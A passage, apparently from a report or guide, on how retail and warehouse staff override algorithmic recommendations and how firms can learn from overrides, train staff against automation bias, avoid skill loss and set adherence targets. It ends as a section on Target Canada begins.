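Researchers could follow most of these steps by studying the supermarket managers who moved orders away from busy days. *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* used orders, shipments and till data from the five stores to explain when managers changed the automated advice. Their changes depended on case size relative to average demand, shelf space, product variety, demand uncertainty and the size of the system's seasonal errors.

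Besides the cost of handling goods, managers seemed to account for the extra sales a store can make when its shelves are better stocked, which the system also ignored. The researchers then built a rule that learns from the managers' behaviour to adjust the automated orders. It did better than the managers, spreading the handling work more evenly across the week while keeping a similar number of days' stock.

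A rule derived from people's decisions can outperform them because people are inconsistent. The researchers drew on the management coefficients theory, which goes back to Edward Bowman's work in 1963 and holds that experienced managers make roughly the right decision on average but vary too much from day to day. A rule fitted to many of their decisions keeps the average and removes the variation.

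A rule learned from staff overrides removes their inconsistency but keeps any mistake they make regularly. Suppose the best plan is to move 10 cases away from Saturday. A manager moves 11 on average, but the number typically varies from that average by 4, so the manager's typical error is √(1² + 4²), or about 4.1 cases. A rule that always moves 11 is off by only 1. If the manager moves 16 on average, however, the rule will be off by 6 every week.

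### Predicting what warehouse packers will do

Packers at Alibaba's warehouses get software-generated instructions on which items to put in which box and in what order, designed to fill each box as fully as possible. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* that packers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages, which increased packing time.

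The researchers distinguish two kinds of departure. Packers make an "information deviation" when they know a better solution than the algorithm's. For example, the algorithm ignored that some items fold or compress, so packers could fit some orders into a smaller box, as Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022) note in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*. Packers make a "complexity deviation" when they are unwilling or unable to follow the instruction exactly. For example, a packer may use a larger box because the items fit the prescribed one only in an intricate arrangement.

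Better data on which items fold would reduce the need for information deviations, but complexity deviations call for instructions that are easier to follow. Sun and colleagues used machine learning to predict which packages packers would switch to a larger box. When the predicted chance of a switch was above 50%, they changed the recommended box before the packer saw it.

They tested the new algorithm by randomly assigning orders to it or to the original. In another abstract of the same paper, Van Mieghem, Sun and colleagues (2022) report that the experiment covered 757 workers and 782,360 packages over two weeks in August and September 2018. Among targeted packages, the share that workers switched to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%. (The other abstract gives 30.1% and 24.5%, almost the same drop.) Miller (2020), in *New algorithm predicts and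 adjusts to human decision-making*, reports that the algorithm could save Alibaba more than $2.6 million a year.

The new algorithm prevented about 6 switches per 100 targeted packages. If the whole time saving came from those, each prevented switch saved about four-fifths of the average packing time for a targeted package. That is possible if packers had been emptying a small box and starting again, but some of the saving may have come from packages that became easier to pack.

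The predictions were often wrong. Under the original algorithm, workers packed about 70% of the targeted packages in the recommended box or a smaller one. Recommending a larger box for those packages would waste cardboard, so a company that copies this method should measure material use as well as packing time.

### Collecting knowledge instead of changed numbers

In both cases, researchers had to infer what staff knew from their actions. A business can also ask staff to provide their knowledge in a form the model can use.

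Recorded overrides can improve the system through Human-Guided Learning, which uses people's judgment to train the model instead of adding it to the model's output. Staff flag an event, and the model estimates its effect on sales. Suppose a manager flags a festival and expects it to sell an extra 40 packs of burger buns. The last three festivals that managers flagged raised sales by 22, 30 and 26 packs, so the model uses the average of 26, which is a better estimate than the manager's. The system still needs the manager to report that a festival is coming.

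Three festivals are not much evidence, so the model might still give the manager's guess some weight. With a weight of 0.4, it would add 0.4 × 40 + 0.6 × 26, or about 32 packs. The weight can fall as more festivals are recorded.

Brau, Aloysius and Siemsen (2023), in *Demand Planning for the Digital Supply Chain*, compared Human-Guided Learning with existing methods in a laboratory experiment and a field study. Human-Guided Learning was more accurate than letting planners adjust the forecast, correcting their judgment statistically, averaging their forecast with the model's, or using their judgment as an input to the model. It performed about as well as integrative judgment learning, a related method that also learns from planners' past judgments, and was sometimes more accurate.

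The other way is to calculate orders from managers' corrected forecasts using FIND (Forecast to Individualized Normative Distribution), the method Flicker (2025) presents in *Managerial Insight and “Optimal” Algorithms*. FIND compares a manager's past forecasts with the demand that followed, then uses the comparison to convert a new forecast into a probability for each possible level of demand.

Suppose that when a manager forecasts sales of 60 candles, demand averages 54, with a standard deviation of 10. If a lost sale costs five times as much as a leftover candle, as in the earlier replenishment example, the system should stock 54 + 0.97 × 10, or about 64. Although the manager's forecast is higher than average demand, stocking 60 would leave the store short about 27% of the time, compared with 17% if it stocked 64.

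In the last four of Flicker's eight experiments, participants received their private hints about demand as images, colours and tones instead of numbers. FIND worked equally well with these, which suggests that it could help managers who sense that a week will be busy but can't say why. However, the participants weren't running real shops, and a real manager's sense of demand may be less reliable than a hint designed to be informative.

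| What staff provide | What the system works out | Best suited to | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A changed order | The pattern behind many changes | Missing costs and wrong constraints | Knowledge is mixed with habit |
| An event flag (Human-Guided Learning) | The size of the effect | Events that recur | The model needs several earlier examples |
| A forecast (FIND) | The manager's bias, the uncertainty and the order | Impressions that are hard to explain | The system needs a record of past forecasts |

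### Recommendations for people who don't always follow them

Most systems calculate their recommendations as if staff will carry out every one. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet instead ask what a system should recommend to someone who follows its advice only some of the time. They describe what actually happens as a mixture:

actual behaviour = θ × recommendation + (1 − θ) × habit

The adherence level, θ, ranges from 0 to 1. In the simplest reading, the person follows each recommendation with probability θ and otherwise does what they did before they had the system. The model covers series of decisions in which each decision affects the situation the person faces next.

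Suppose a store can order two days' worth of strawberries at once and earn 100 euros. The best plan is a small order today and another tomorrow, which earns 110 euros because less fruit spoils. But the manager is used to ordering every other day. If they place the small order and then skip tomorrow's, the shelf empties and the store earns only 60 euros. Recommending the best plan therefore earns, on average,

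(1 − θ) × 100 + θ × [θ × 110 + (1 − θ) × 60]

| Adherence | Average profit from recommending the best plan |
|---|---|
| 100% | 110 euros |
| 90% | 104.50 euros |
| 80% | 100 euros |
| 60% | 94 euros |
| 40% | 92 euros |

If adherence is below 80%, the system should recommend the two-day order, even though the "optimal" order would earn more if the manager followed the recommendation. The two-day order earns 100 euros because the manager would place it anyway. At 60% adherence, the store earns less with the "optimal" recommendation than it did before it had a system.

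Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that this kind of loss can be arbitrarily large, depending on the problem, whereas recommendations calculated for the right adherence level never do worse than the existing habit. They also show that the best advice changes in steps as adherence falls. In a simulated maintenance problem where operators never repaired a machine unless they followed the advice, the standard recommendations remained best until adherence fell below 88%. Below that level, the standard recommendations lost up to 13.34% of the achievable return. When operators already repaired broken machines out of habit, the loss was at most about 4%.

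If each decision doesn't affect the others, the best recommendation is the same whether staff follow the system always or only sometimes. A company can therefore limit its analysis of adherence to decisions that do affect each other, such as successive orders, markdowns or staff moves. Before launching a system, it can simulate past weeks using the adherence rate from its log instead of assuming that staff follow every recommendation.

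A system that always recommends the manager's habit will never change it, even when a change would help. In the model, when the advice is adjusted to the manager's level of adherence, higher adherence never hurts and usually helps. The strawberry store would earn the full 110 euros if the manager learned to order daily, or if the system placed the second order automatically. Until then, the recommendation is accurate if the screen describes it as the best order for a store that orders every other day.

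### Exaggerating to make people act

A system's designer can also respond to users' inertia by overstating how much needs to change. Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner (2023), in *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations*, found signs of this in room prices at nine hotels. A revenue management company's algorithm changed its recommended prices about once a week, but managers changed the actual prices only about once every 35 days. Managers could accept a recommendation with one click, while setting a different price took more work. In the main sample, 84% of price changes copied the recommendation exactly, rising to 95% when the recommended price had moved by more than 10%.

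When managers set a price themselves, they moved it by only about 0.72% for every 1% change in the recommendation. The researchers explain the pattern with a model in which managers find changing prices tiresome and the algorithm's designer wants them to do it more often. In the model, the designer exaggerates each recommended change to make it look more urgent, and managers learn to allow for the exaggeration.

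The researchers estimate that the recommendations exaggerated changes by a factor of about 1.2. If a room costs 100 euros and the algorithm's best estimate is 110, it recommends 112. A manager who allows for the exaggeration can work back to 110, but one who accepts the recommendation with a click charges 112.

Garcia and colleagues could not inspect the algorithm, so they inferred the exaggeration from how managers responded. Managers who habitually averaged the recommendation with their own figure, like the one in the burger bun example, would also apply only part of a recommended change. The factor of 1.2 is therefore less certain than the finding that managers rarely changed prices.

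The exaggeration seems to have achieved little. The researchers estimate that a hotel would lose profit by never changing its prices, and that the existing arrangement avoided only 1% to 3% of that loss. Letting the algorithm set prices would avoid 4% to 36% of it, even though managers had more relevant information than the algorithm. About 80% of the gain would come from changing prices more often, and only about 10% from ending the exaggeration.

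Losing managers' trust could do more harm than a few wrong prices. A manager who suspects exaggeration will discount every recommendation, including an unexaggerated one after a real jump in demand, and this gives the designer a reason to exaggerate more. The log also becomes harder to interpret. If the manager changes 112 to 110, it looks like an override, even though 110 was the algorithm's actual estimate.

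A business that wants staff to act can show the true estimate and what waiting would cost. Showing "110 euros; keeping 100 loses about 30 euros a day" conveys as much urgency as showing an inflated estimate of 112 euros, and it lets the manager check afterwards whether the figures were right.

Hotel managers' delays in updating prices can also help estimate how customers respond to price. Prices usually rise when demand is strong, so comparing bookings at high and low prices is misleading. But if two similar days had the same recommended price, and the hotel charged less on one because the manager had not yet updated the price, the difference in bookings is better evidence of the effect of price. Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner (2022) used such delays to estimate this effect in *Demand Estimation Using Managerial Responses to Automated Price Recommendations*.

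### Training models on managers' decisions

A business with enough records can train a model to make decisions the way its managers do. Kujanpää, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Learning to Staff*, using data from 31,366 work shifts at Amazon's partly automated sorting systems. Managers there move workers between processing lines to clear bottlenecks, but a move that helps one line can create a bottleneck in another.

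The researchers compared three ways of learning from these records. They trained one model to copy every decision. They trained a second the same way, then trained it further on the shifts with the best results. They trained a third with offline reinforcement learning, which gives more weight to decisions that turned out better than expected and doesn't require experimenting on a live warehouse.

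| Training method | Simulated output compared with managers' recorded decisions |
|---|---|
| Copy every decision | +1.6% |
| Copy every decision, then train on the best shifts | +2.1% |
| Offline reinforcement learning | +2.4% |

These figures don't show that the models would beat managers in a real warehouse, because the models could respond when a simulated queue grew longer than the real one had, while the managers' decisions were replayed unchanged from the log. Comparisons between the three models are more reliable because all three were tested in the same simulators. Training further on the best shifts gained half a percentage point over copying everything and came close to the more complicated method. The researchers consider it the better starting point for real use because its training was more stable and it handled unfamiliar situations better in early tests.

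Some of the best shifts may have had easy orders or a full team, so it would be fairer to choose the shifts that did best given their workload and staffing.

Kujanpää and colleagues also trained language models, which can work from the kind of written summary that managers use. A mid-sized model that was only prompted performed at least 2% worse than the managers' recorded decisions. A smaller model trained on those decisions came within 0.5% of them, and after further training on pairs of options that a simulator had ranked, it performed 0.6% better than them. The same simulator was used to test the model, so some of that gain may not carry over to a real warehouse.

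In one early attempt, researchers trained a model on cases where the chosen action had improved output. The model learned to move workers far too often because the training data included too few cases where leaving everyone in place was best. A retailer that trained its ordering system only on successful overrides could have the same problem, so the training data should also include cases where staff were right to accept the system's recommendation.

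#### Learning the wrong lesson

Harmful overrides are a more obvious danger. At the car-parts retailer where only about one override in five was corrective, a model trained on all of them would mostly learn mistakes. It would also learn mistakes from harmful acceptances that nobody has found.

A model trained on flawed decisions can be less flawed than the people who made them. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* describes a study by Hu and colleagues (2025) of small loans, in which human evaluators favoured female applicants. Models trained on their decisions reduced this bias even without correction, and removing the bias from the training data could reduce it further. But a retailer should not count on a similar improvement if its managers all make the same mistake.

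A business could use predictions like those that Huelden and colleagues made for price overrides at Zalando to keep weak overrides out of its training data. It would need to test the predictions by letting some of the overrides predicted to be weak take effect.

Sound overrides can also mislead a model trained on them if the log leaves out the reason. Suppose managers correctly add 40 bags of charcoal in one week out of ten, when there is a festival. A model without festival data will learn to add about 4 bags every week, which is too few for the festival and too many the rest of the time. Statistical methods can correct for some missing information, but asking managers for the event's name and date is easier.

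Pressure to follow recommendations makes the override log less informative. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) analyses people who avoid departing from a recommendation, for example because doing so triggers an audit. Their decisions then reveal less of what they know.

#### When staff expect a correction

Staff may also change their behaviour once they realise that the software corrects their figures. Suppose managers have been adding 40 units for events that sell only 20 extra, so the software starts halving their additions. A manager who still believes an event needs 40 extra units now enters 80. The software adds 40, which is 20 too many. After the next update, it divides the manager's figures by four, and the manager enters 160.

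No field study has measured this kind of escalation in ordering. The closest evidence comes from the hotel managers, who appear to have discounted recommendations they expected to be exaggerated. Staff have just as much reason to inflate their figures if they expect the system to shrink them.

The chain can reduce the temptation to inflate forecasts by showing the correction before the manager confirms: "You entered 40. Your last six event forecasts were about twice too high, so the system will add 20." The manager should be able to object by giving a new fact, such as a larger venue, but not by entering a bigger number. An event flag avoids most of the problem because it has no number to inflate. A manager could still invent a festival, but a planner can easily check whether it took place.

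## Training staff to judge recommendations

If managers learned to add 20 units for an event that sells an extra 20, the software would have nothing to correct. Companies hope training will make managers' adjustments this accurate, but different types of training change different things.

| Kind of training | Example in a shop | What it could change |
|---|---|---|
| Warning about automation bias | A short video tells managers that people often approve wrong orders | Whether managers intend to check |
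| Explaining the system | A trainer shows what the forecast includes and leaves out | Which recommendations managers check |
| Meeting failures | Managers practise on orders, a few of which rest on a wrong stock count | Whether managers check as a habit |
| Feedback | A report shows what a manager's own overrides earned | How far managers trust their hunches |
| Teaching the task | Managers work out orders by hand | Whether managers recognise a wrong order when they look at it |

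Warnings are the cheapest form of training and probably the weakest. They did not stop the students in Skitka's flight experiment from following most of the automated aid's wrong instructions. The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. But one kind of training reduced it in a series of Berlin experiments that Dietrich Manzey, who co-wrote the review, also worked on.

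### Meeting failures in practice

The Berlin experiments used a simulated spacecraft. Five subsystems kept the cabin's oxygen, pressure and other conditions within limits. When a subsystem broke, an automated aid raised an alarm, named the fault and recommended a repair. Participants could check the diagnosis against tank levels, flow rates and graphs. They also had to record a reading every minute and respond to a signal that appeared at random.

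Each piece of evidence stayed hidden until the participant clicked on it, then appeared for ten seconds. This let the researchers measure checking directly, as the share of relevant evidence a participant opened before accepting a diagnosis, but a shop's approval log has no comparable measure.

In work published in 2006 and 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey told all their participants that a diagnostic aid might fail, but let only some of them experience false diagnoses during training. Those participants later checked diagnoses more thoroughly than the ones who had only heard the warning, although the training didn't eliminate complacency. They still assumed that nothing was wrong when the aid reported no fault, and the training had no effect on how often they looked at the evidence during those periods.

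In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey then tried the reverse. They trained 24 engineering students and again warned all of them, but for half the group the aid failed to report two of the ten faults in training. After each 20-minute unit, the experimenter told participants how many faults they had detected. In the test, the aid handled nine faults correctly, then missed one, later missed another and finally gave a wrong diagnosis.

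| | Warned only | Also met missed faults in training |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks on evidence per minute while the aid reported no fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Missed the first fault that the aid didn't report | 80% | 18% |
| Missed the second fault that the aid didn't report | 22% | 18% |
| Relevant evidence opened before accepting a diagnosis | About 60% | About 60% |
| Accepted the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

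The training prevented most omission errors the first time the aid missed a fault. By the second time, participants who had only been warned did almost as well, because they had experienced a real failure. Training therefore let people learn from a failure that did no damage. Without it, shop staff might have to learn from a real one, such as an empty milk shelf on a Saturday.

But the training did not make participants any less likely to accept a wrong diagnosis. If this holds for ordering, a manager who has practised on wrong stock counts will check the listed items more carefully but still not notice that one is missing. Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should include failures of every function the system performs.

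### One failure at the start

*Misuse of automation*, by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, describes a larger experiment from 2010 with 88 engineering students, who first had to pass a test in diagnosing faults without the aid. All the students were then warned to check the aid's diagnoses. For half of them, its first diagnosis in the main session was wrong. The aid then gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before a final wrong one.

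Of the 44 students who had seen the early failure, 2 accepted the final wrong diagnosis (4.5%), compared with 9 of the other 44 (20.4%). The difference is statistically significant but imprecise, and the true benefit could be about 3 to 29 percentage points. Whether 5 or 20 correct diagnoses came first made no significant difference.

Students' trust in the aid fell sharply after the early failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. They did not check less as their trust returned. On average, they opened 97% of the necessary evidence, compared with 92% for students who had not seen a failure, and did not take significantly longer. So managers could see a failure in training without permanently losing confidence in the system. However, the session lasted only two hours, and a store manager will use the system for years.

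The researchers stopped the simulation after the final diagnosis and asked students what they had seen. Of the 11 who accepted the diagnosis, 6 had not opened all the evidence, and 4 had opened all of it but could not correctly report what it showed. Only 1 accepted the diagnosis knowing that the evidence contradicted it.

Those four had performed the check without taking in the result. In a related experiment with the same simulation, people who caught the aid's mistake slowed down when they reached the contradictory evidence, while those who missed it kept to their usual pace. A manager who ticks a box marked "shelf checked" could easily fail to take in the result too. Training should get managers used to entering the number they counted, which they can't do without looking at the result.

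Only about 12% of all the students in this experiment accepted the wrong diagnosis, compared with 74% in the previous one. The test of manual skill may partly explain this, because it excluded anyone who could not diagnose faults unaided. The experiments also differed in other ways, including the software version and what the aid did after a diagnosis, so the comparison is only weak evidence that people judge advice better when they know the task.

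#### A week later, and with unfamiliar failures

In another experiment, 45 people trained for three and a half hours on a simulated control task and were tested a week later. Depending on the group, the aid they trained with was fully reliable, missed some faults or misdiagnosed some. People whose aid had missed faults were very prone to accept a wrong diagnosis in the test, so the difference between the effects of the two kinds of failure lasted beyond the day of training. Differences in trust between the groups disappeared during the three-hour test.

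No course can cover every failure, but letting people explore how a system behaves may prepare them better for failures the course doesn't cover. In a study of autopilot training, people who explored the system with guidance were more likely than other trainees to work out what had failed, and they chose a working mode faster than people without the training.

A chain could give managers a practice copy of the ordering system. A manager might change the stock count from 15 to 3 and see the order rise from two cases to three, then mark a delivery as lost and see how the order changes. Someone who has done this has a better chance of tracing a strange order to its cause, even if the course did not cover that cause.

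### Physicians with AI training

General AI courses are easier to buy than practice with a company's own system. The most relevant randomised evidence comes from medicine. Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The physicians diagnosed six written cases with recommendations from a language model. Half of the physicians received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases.

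All the physicians had taken the course. Those who saw only correct recommendations scored about 85% on diagnostic reasoning, and those who saw some wrong ones scored about 73%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Wrong advice evidently still affected physicians who had taken the course. The course may have reduced the effect, but there was no untrained group to compare them with.

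To measure the effect of training, a trial has to randomly assign who gets the training and test people on both correct and incorrect recommendations.

### West Point cadets and the public

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 university-educated members of the public aged 25 or under. The cadets receive military training and some teaching about AI. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or enemy, using the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds they then received advice, described as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

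Across all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the AI was right, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0% of the time. When the AI was wrong, the rates were about 8% and 18%, after adjustment for differences such as age and sex.

The difference does not show that the cadets' training worked, because nobody assigned people to West Point at random. The academy selects its students, and the cadets were better at the task from the start, correctly identifying 77% of aircraft in practice rounds, compared with 52% for the public. The cadets were all at an American academy and mostly men, while the public sample came from nine countries and was mostly women. The public also answered the survey in 2022 and the cadets in May 2025, after chatbots had made AI's mistakes far more familiar.

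The cadets still did better after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and for people's knowledge and experience of AI. Neither factor predicted who would follow wrong advice. The study therefore offers little support for the idea that the cadets did better because they knew more about AI.

The researchers also report that the two groups rejected correct advice equally often, about 45% of the time. This figure is probably too high. The 702 members of the public each had five easy rounds, and about 45% of rounds came with AI advice, so they had about 1,580 easy rounds with advice (702 × 5 × 0.45). The analysis includes 1,592 rounds, so it seems to count those in which the AI agreed with the person's first answer. Someone who was right, saw that the AI agreed and kept their answer would then be counted as rejecting correct advice.

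Cadets paid attention to how well the adviser had been tested, which is a more useful result for trainers. They changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser had been tested extensively and in 4.6% when it was still being tested. The public changed theirs almost equally often in both cases. A chain could teach managers to make the same distinction, for example by telling them that the system has forecast tinned food for three years but started on flowers last month.

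### Feedback, tips and teaching the task

De Véricourt and Gurkan used a model to show that experience with a system does not necessarily teach people when to trust it, because they see only some of the results. Feedback therefore has to cover the recommendations a manager accepted as well as those they changed.

It also has to separate kinds of override. Suppose a manager made 30 overrides in three months and, in the chain's ledger, a corrective override saves 60 euros and a harmful one costs 10.

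| Reason given | Overrides | Corrective | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local event | 10 | 7 | 7 × 60 − 3 × 10 = +390 euros |
| My own judgment | 20 | 2 | 2 × 60 − 18 × 10 = −60 euros |
| Total | 30 | 9 | +330 euros |

If a report gave only the total, this manager would see no reason to change. The breakdown suggests that they should keep reporting events and act on fewer hunches. But 2 out of 20 could easily be bad luck, so the chain should first check whether hunches lose money across all its managers. If they do, it can present this as a general result, with the manager's own figures as an example.

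Feedback on a decision should be based on what the manager could have known at the time. Criticising a manager for accepting a sound order recommendation because the product happened to sell out teaches them to override sound recommendations.

#### Short tips learned from data

A chain can also use its records to decide what to teach. Bastani and colleagues developed an algorithm that compares people's decisions with the best available ones and looks for a short rule that would improve results most. They tested it in a computer game where participants managed a virtual kitchen. People who received the algorithm's tips performed better than people given tips chosen in simpler ways. They combined the tips with their own experience instead of following them blindly, and found improvements that the tips did not mention.

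An ordering chain might find that it could prevent many omission errors with one rule, such as counting the shelf when an item that usually sells every day has sold nothing for three days. A manager can learn that in a minute and apply it without understanding the forecast. But the kitchen game had clear rules and a known best strategy, so a chain should try a tip in some of its stores before teaching it everywhere. A rule that worked for yoghurt could lead managers to make many unnecessary counts of slow-selling items such as shoe polish.

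Tips can't replace knowing how to work out an order. A manager who can do the subtraction by hand will notice that an order for 24 makes no sense when 60 units are on the shelf. New staff should learn this before they see a recommendation, because otherwise they have nothing to compare it with.

#### People learn in different ways

In Krakowski and colleagues' sales-force experiment, people could perform worse with AI support that did not match their cognitive styles than with no AI support. The matched version changed other things besides the training, so the experiment does not show how much the training contributed. Still, the result means that a chain should check who gets worse after a course, as well as the average result. Some managers may need more practice cases, and others a clearer explanation of why the system makes its recommendations.

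### What the rest of the organisation teaches

People also learn from the rules and routines around them. Kahn and colleagues' *AI Safety and Automation Bias* compares two American air-defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's AEGIS. Both track aircraft and missiles and can fire without human input, but the Army and Navy trained their crews to use them very differently.

The Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default for Patriot because an incoming ballistic missile leaves very little time to decide. Critics said Patriot training relied on rote drills instead of developing judgment. The system had also done well in the 1991 Gulf War, which gave crews more reason to trust it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units twice mistook allied aircraft for threats, and three people died. In some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, the system was in a mode that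 required human approval, and the operator approved the engagement.

The Navy gave people a larger role. Several qualified sailors help identify each aircraft, even when AEGIS could do it automatically, and a 1991 training manual warned them that the identification equipment might be faulty. This approach did not rule out disasters either. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. AEGIS had correctly shown a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian boats at the time, reported a descending military one.

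These cases cannot isolate the effect of training, because a later review of the Patriot incidents also blamed the software, displays and operating procedures, and the Vincennes crew were under extreme stress. The cases do show that requiring approval does little if everything else conditions people to approve. A chain has a similar problem to the Army's if it runs a course on checking orders and then tells managers to clear the whole list by 7 a.m.

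Training also goes out of date when the system changes. Boeing added software to its 737 Max that could push the aircraft's nose down, and did not explain the change well enough to pilots. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. American investigators found that the pilots had not reacted as Boeing had assumed.

In a shop, the danger is mostly financial. Managers who have learned to add stock for local events may order too much once an update includes those events in the forecast. They need to be told before the update and, ideally, to practise on a few orders that show how the recommendations will change.

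### Loss of skill

Someone who rarely makes a decision unaided may get worse at it. The best-known recent evidence comes from Budzyń and colleagues (2025), who studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. The doctors still performed some colonoscopies without it. The share of these unaided examinations in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% in the three months before the AI was introduced to 22.4% in the three months after.

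The drop may mean that doctors had come to depend on the AI, but the study was observational. The centres did not choose at random which patients to examine without AI, so those patients may have differed from the earlier ones. The doctors' workload or other conditions could also have changed. The study did not test whether unaided practice would have prevented the drop.

Experiments suggest that people lose the skills that the system takes over completely. In the spacecraft simulation, people who carried out the repairs themselves got better at stabilising the system by hand, but people whose aid also did the repairs did not. People with an aid all improved at diagnosing faults about as much as people without one, perhaps because they still had to check the aid's diagnoses. A manager who regularly checks order lines might likewise stay good at spotting errors but forget how to build an order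 from scratch.

In 2009, ice on an Air France jet over the Atlantic led to inconsistent speed readings, and the autopilot switched itself off. The crew then stalled the aircraft, and it crashed. Kahn and colleagues note the concern that automation had eroded pilots' flying skills, although many confusing warnings also contributed. A German study of chemical and pharmaceutical plants, based on 21 interviews and a survey of 210 people, found that loss of skill there had mostly economic consequences.

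For a store, the main risk is a day when the system is down. Suppose a manager who is out of practice loses 300 euros more that day than one who has kept in practice. Ten minutes of unaided practice a month comes to two hours a year, or 40 euros if the manager's time costs 20 euros an hour. The practice pays for itself if the system is down for more than about one day every seven and a half years.

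Managers can practice as part of their normal work. Once a month, the software hides its recommendations for ten order lines, the manager works out the orders by hand, and the screen then shows both sets of figures. The manager compares them and decides what to send. This maintains the skill managers need during an outage and gives the chain a record of what they would have ordered without advice.

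### A sample programme for store and shift managers

The example programme below combines the methods with the best evidence, but nobody has tested it as a whole, and its times and pass marks are starting values.

| Stage | Time | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| The task | 60 minutes | Trainees work out ten orders by hand, and shift managers also build one day's roster |
| The system | 30 minutes | Trainees change stock counts, deliveries and staff availability in a practice copy and watch the recommendations change |
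| Failures | 60 minutes | Trainees work through 60 recommendations, 6 of them wrong, with feedback after every 20 |
| Test | 45 minutes | Trainees judge 40 new recommendations without help |
| Follow-up | 10 minutes a month | Trainees order ten lines unaided and review a few of their recent decisions |

The first recommendation in the practice hour is wrong because, in an experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues, a single failure at the start had a lasting effect. The other five wrong recommendations come at irregular intervals among sound ones, so trainees also get used to long stretches in which the system is right. The photograph of the shelf, the delivery record and the calendar of local events each open only when clicked, so the trainer can see whether each trainee checked them or guessed.

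The cases should cover every way in which the system can fail, as well as sound recommendations that look wrong:

| What the trainee sees | What the evidence shows | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| An order for 24 jars, with 15 in stock | The shelf holds 3 | Correct the count, which raises the order to 36 |
| No order for oat milk, with 60 in stock | The shelf is empty | Correct the count and order |
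| Two cases of rice, to get 24 bags | The supplier now ships 24 bags to a case | Correct the case size and order one case |
| A normal order for burger buns | A school nearby has a sports day on Saturday | Add the event |
| A surprisingly small order of Christmas chocolate | The forecast includes Christmas, and a delivery is on its way | Accept |
| A Saturday shift for Ana | Ana now has a course on Saturdays | Correct Ana's availability |
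| One person fewer than usual on Tuesday | The forecast already allows for a road closure | Accept |

The list should leave out the oat milk, so that trainees have to notice for themselves that it is missing. Without a case like this, the course would not cover omission errors.

#### Scoring both kinds of error

A course that only teaches managers to catch mistakes can lose money. In the chain's ledger, staff caught 40% of wrong recommendations and changed 18% of sound ones. If training raised the first figure to 50%, they would make 10 more corrective overrides per thousand recommendations, worth 600 euros. But if it also made them more suspicious and raised the second figure to 25%, they would make 63 more harmful overrides, which would cost 630 euros. The chain would then lose 30 euros per thousand recommendations, plus the price of the course.

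The test therefore contains 20 sound and 20 wrong recommendations in random order, and trainees must get at least 15 of each right. Trainees who approve everything or change everything fail, because they score 0 on one of the two sets. They earn the point for a wrong recommendation only if their change corrects it.

| Share of each kind that the trainee can judge correctly | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
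| 60% | 2% |
| 80% | 65% |
| 90% | 98% |

The test separates weak managers from strong ones fairly well, but about a third of those who can judge 80% of recommendations correctly will fail by bad luck. Managers who fail should get more practice on the type of case they missed and then take a second test with new recommendations. Until they pass, they can still correct facts such as stock counts, while a colleague reviews their other changes.

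Half of the recommendations in the test are wrong because a realistic error rate would produce too few wrong ones to score. Trainers should explain this to managers, who may otherwise return to their stores expecting half of the recommended orders to be wrong.

A manager who passes can judge recommendations when they have time and know that someone is watching, but they may not do so during a delivery on a busy Saturday. To find out, the chain can train a random half of its stores first, then compare how often trained and untrained stores catch planted errors and how often they change sound recommendations. Repeating the comparison after six months would show whether the effect lasts longer than the few hours or days that the laboratory experiments covered.

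## Setting targets, enforcement and accountability

A manager who has passed the test will still pay attention to whatever head office measures. A chain may be tempted to set an adherence target because the log already contains the figure. In the chain's ledger, staff follow 800 of every 1,000 recommendations, and their 200 overrides gain 800 euros. A 90% target would require managers to drop 100 of those overrides, and the result would depend on which ones they dropped.

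| Overrides that managers give up | Harmful ones left | Corrective ones left | Gain from overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful | 60 | 40 | +1,800 euros |
| 80 harmful, 20 corrective | 80 | 20 | +400 euros |
| 60 harmful, 40 corrective | 100 | 0 | −1,000 euros |

Adherence is 90% in all three cases. If k of the 100 abandoned overrides are corrective, the target changes profit by 10 × (100 − k) − 60k euros, so it raises profit only if k is 14 or less.

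Managers could easily drop corrective overrides first, because finding a miscounted shelf requires a walk to the back of the store, while trimming an order out of habit takes a second. Tech Policy Press' *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop* argues that scarce time and productivity targets turn careful review into routine acceptance.

Managers can also meet the target and still order the quantity they want. Suppose the system recommends an order of 24 units based on a stock of 15. A manager who wants 36 can enter a stock of 3, wait for the system to recommend 36, and accept. The log then records perfect adherence, and the store carries an extra case of 12 until someone counts the shelf again.

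### A stock target at Target Canada

The American retailer Target opened its first Canadian stores in 2013 and filed for bankruptcy protection there in January 2015. Joe Castaldo spoke to close to 30 former employees for his Canadian Business magazine article *The Last Days of Target*, which describes how some of them made a stock measure look better than it was.

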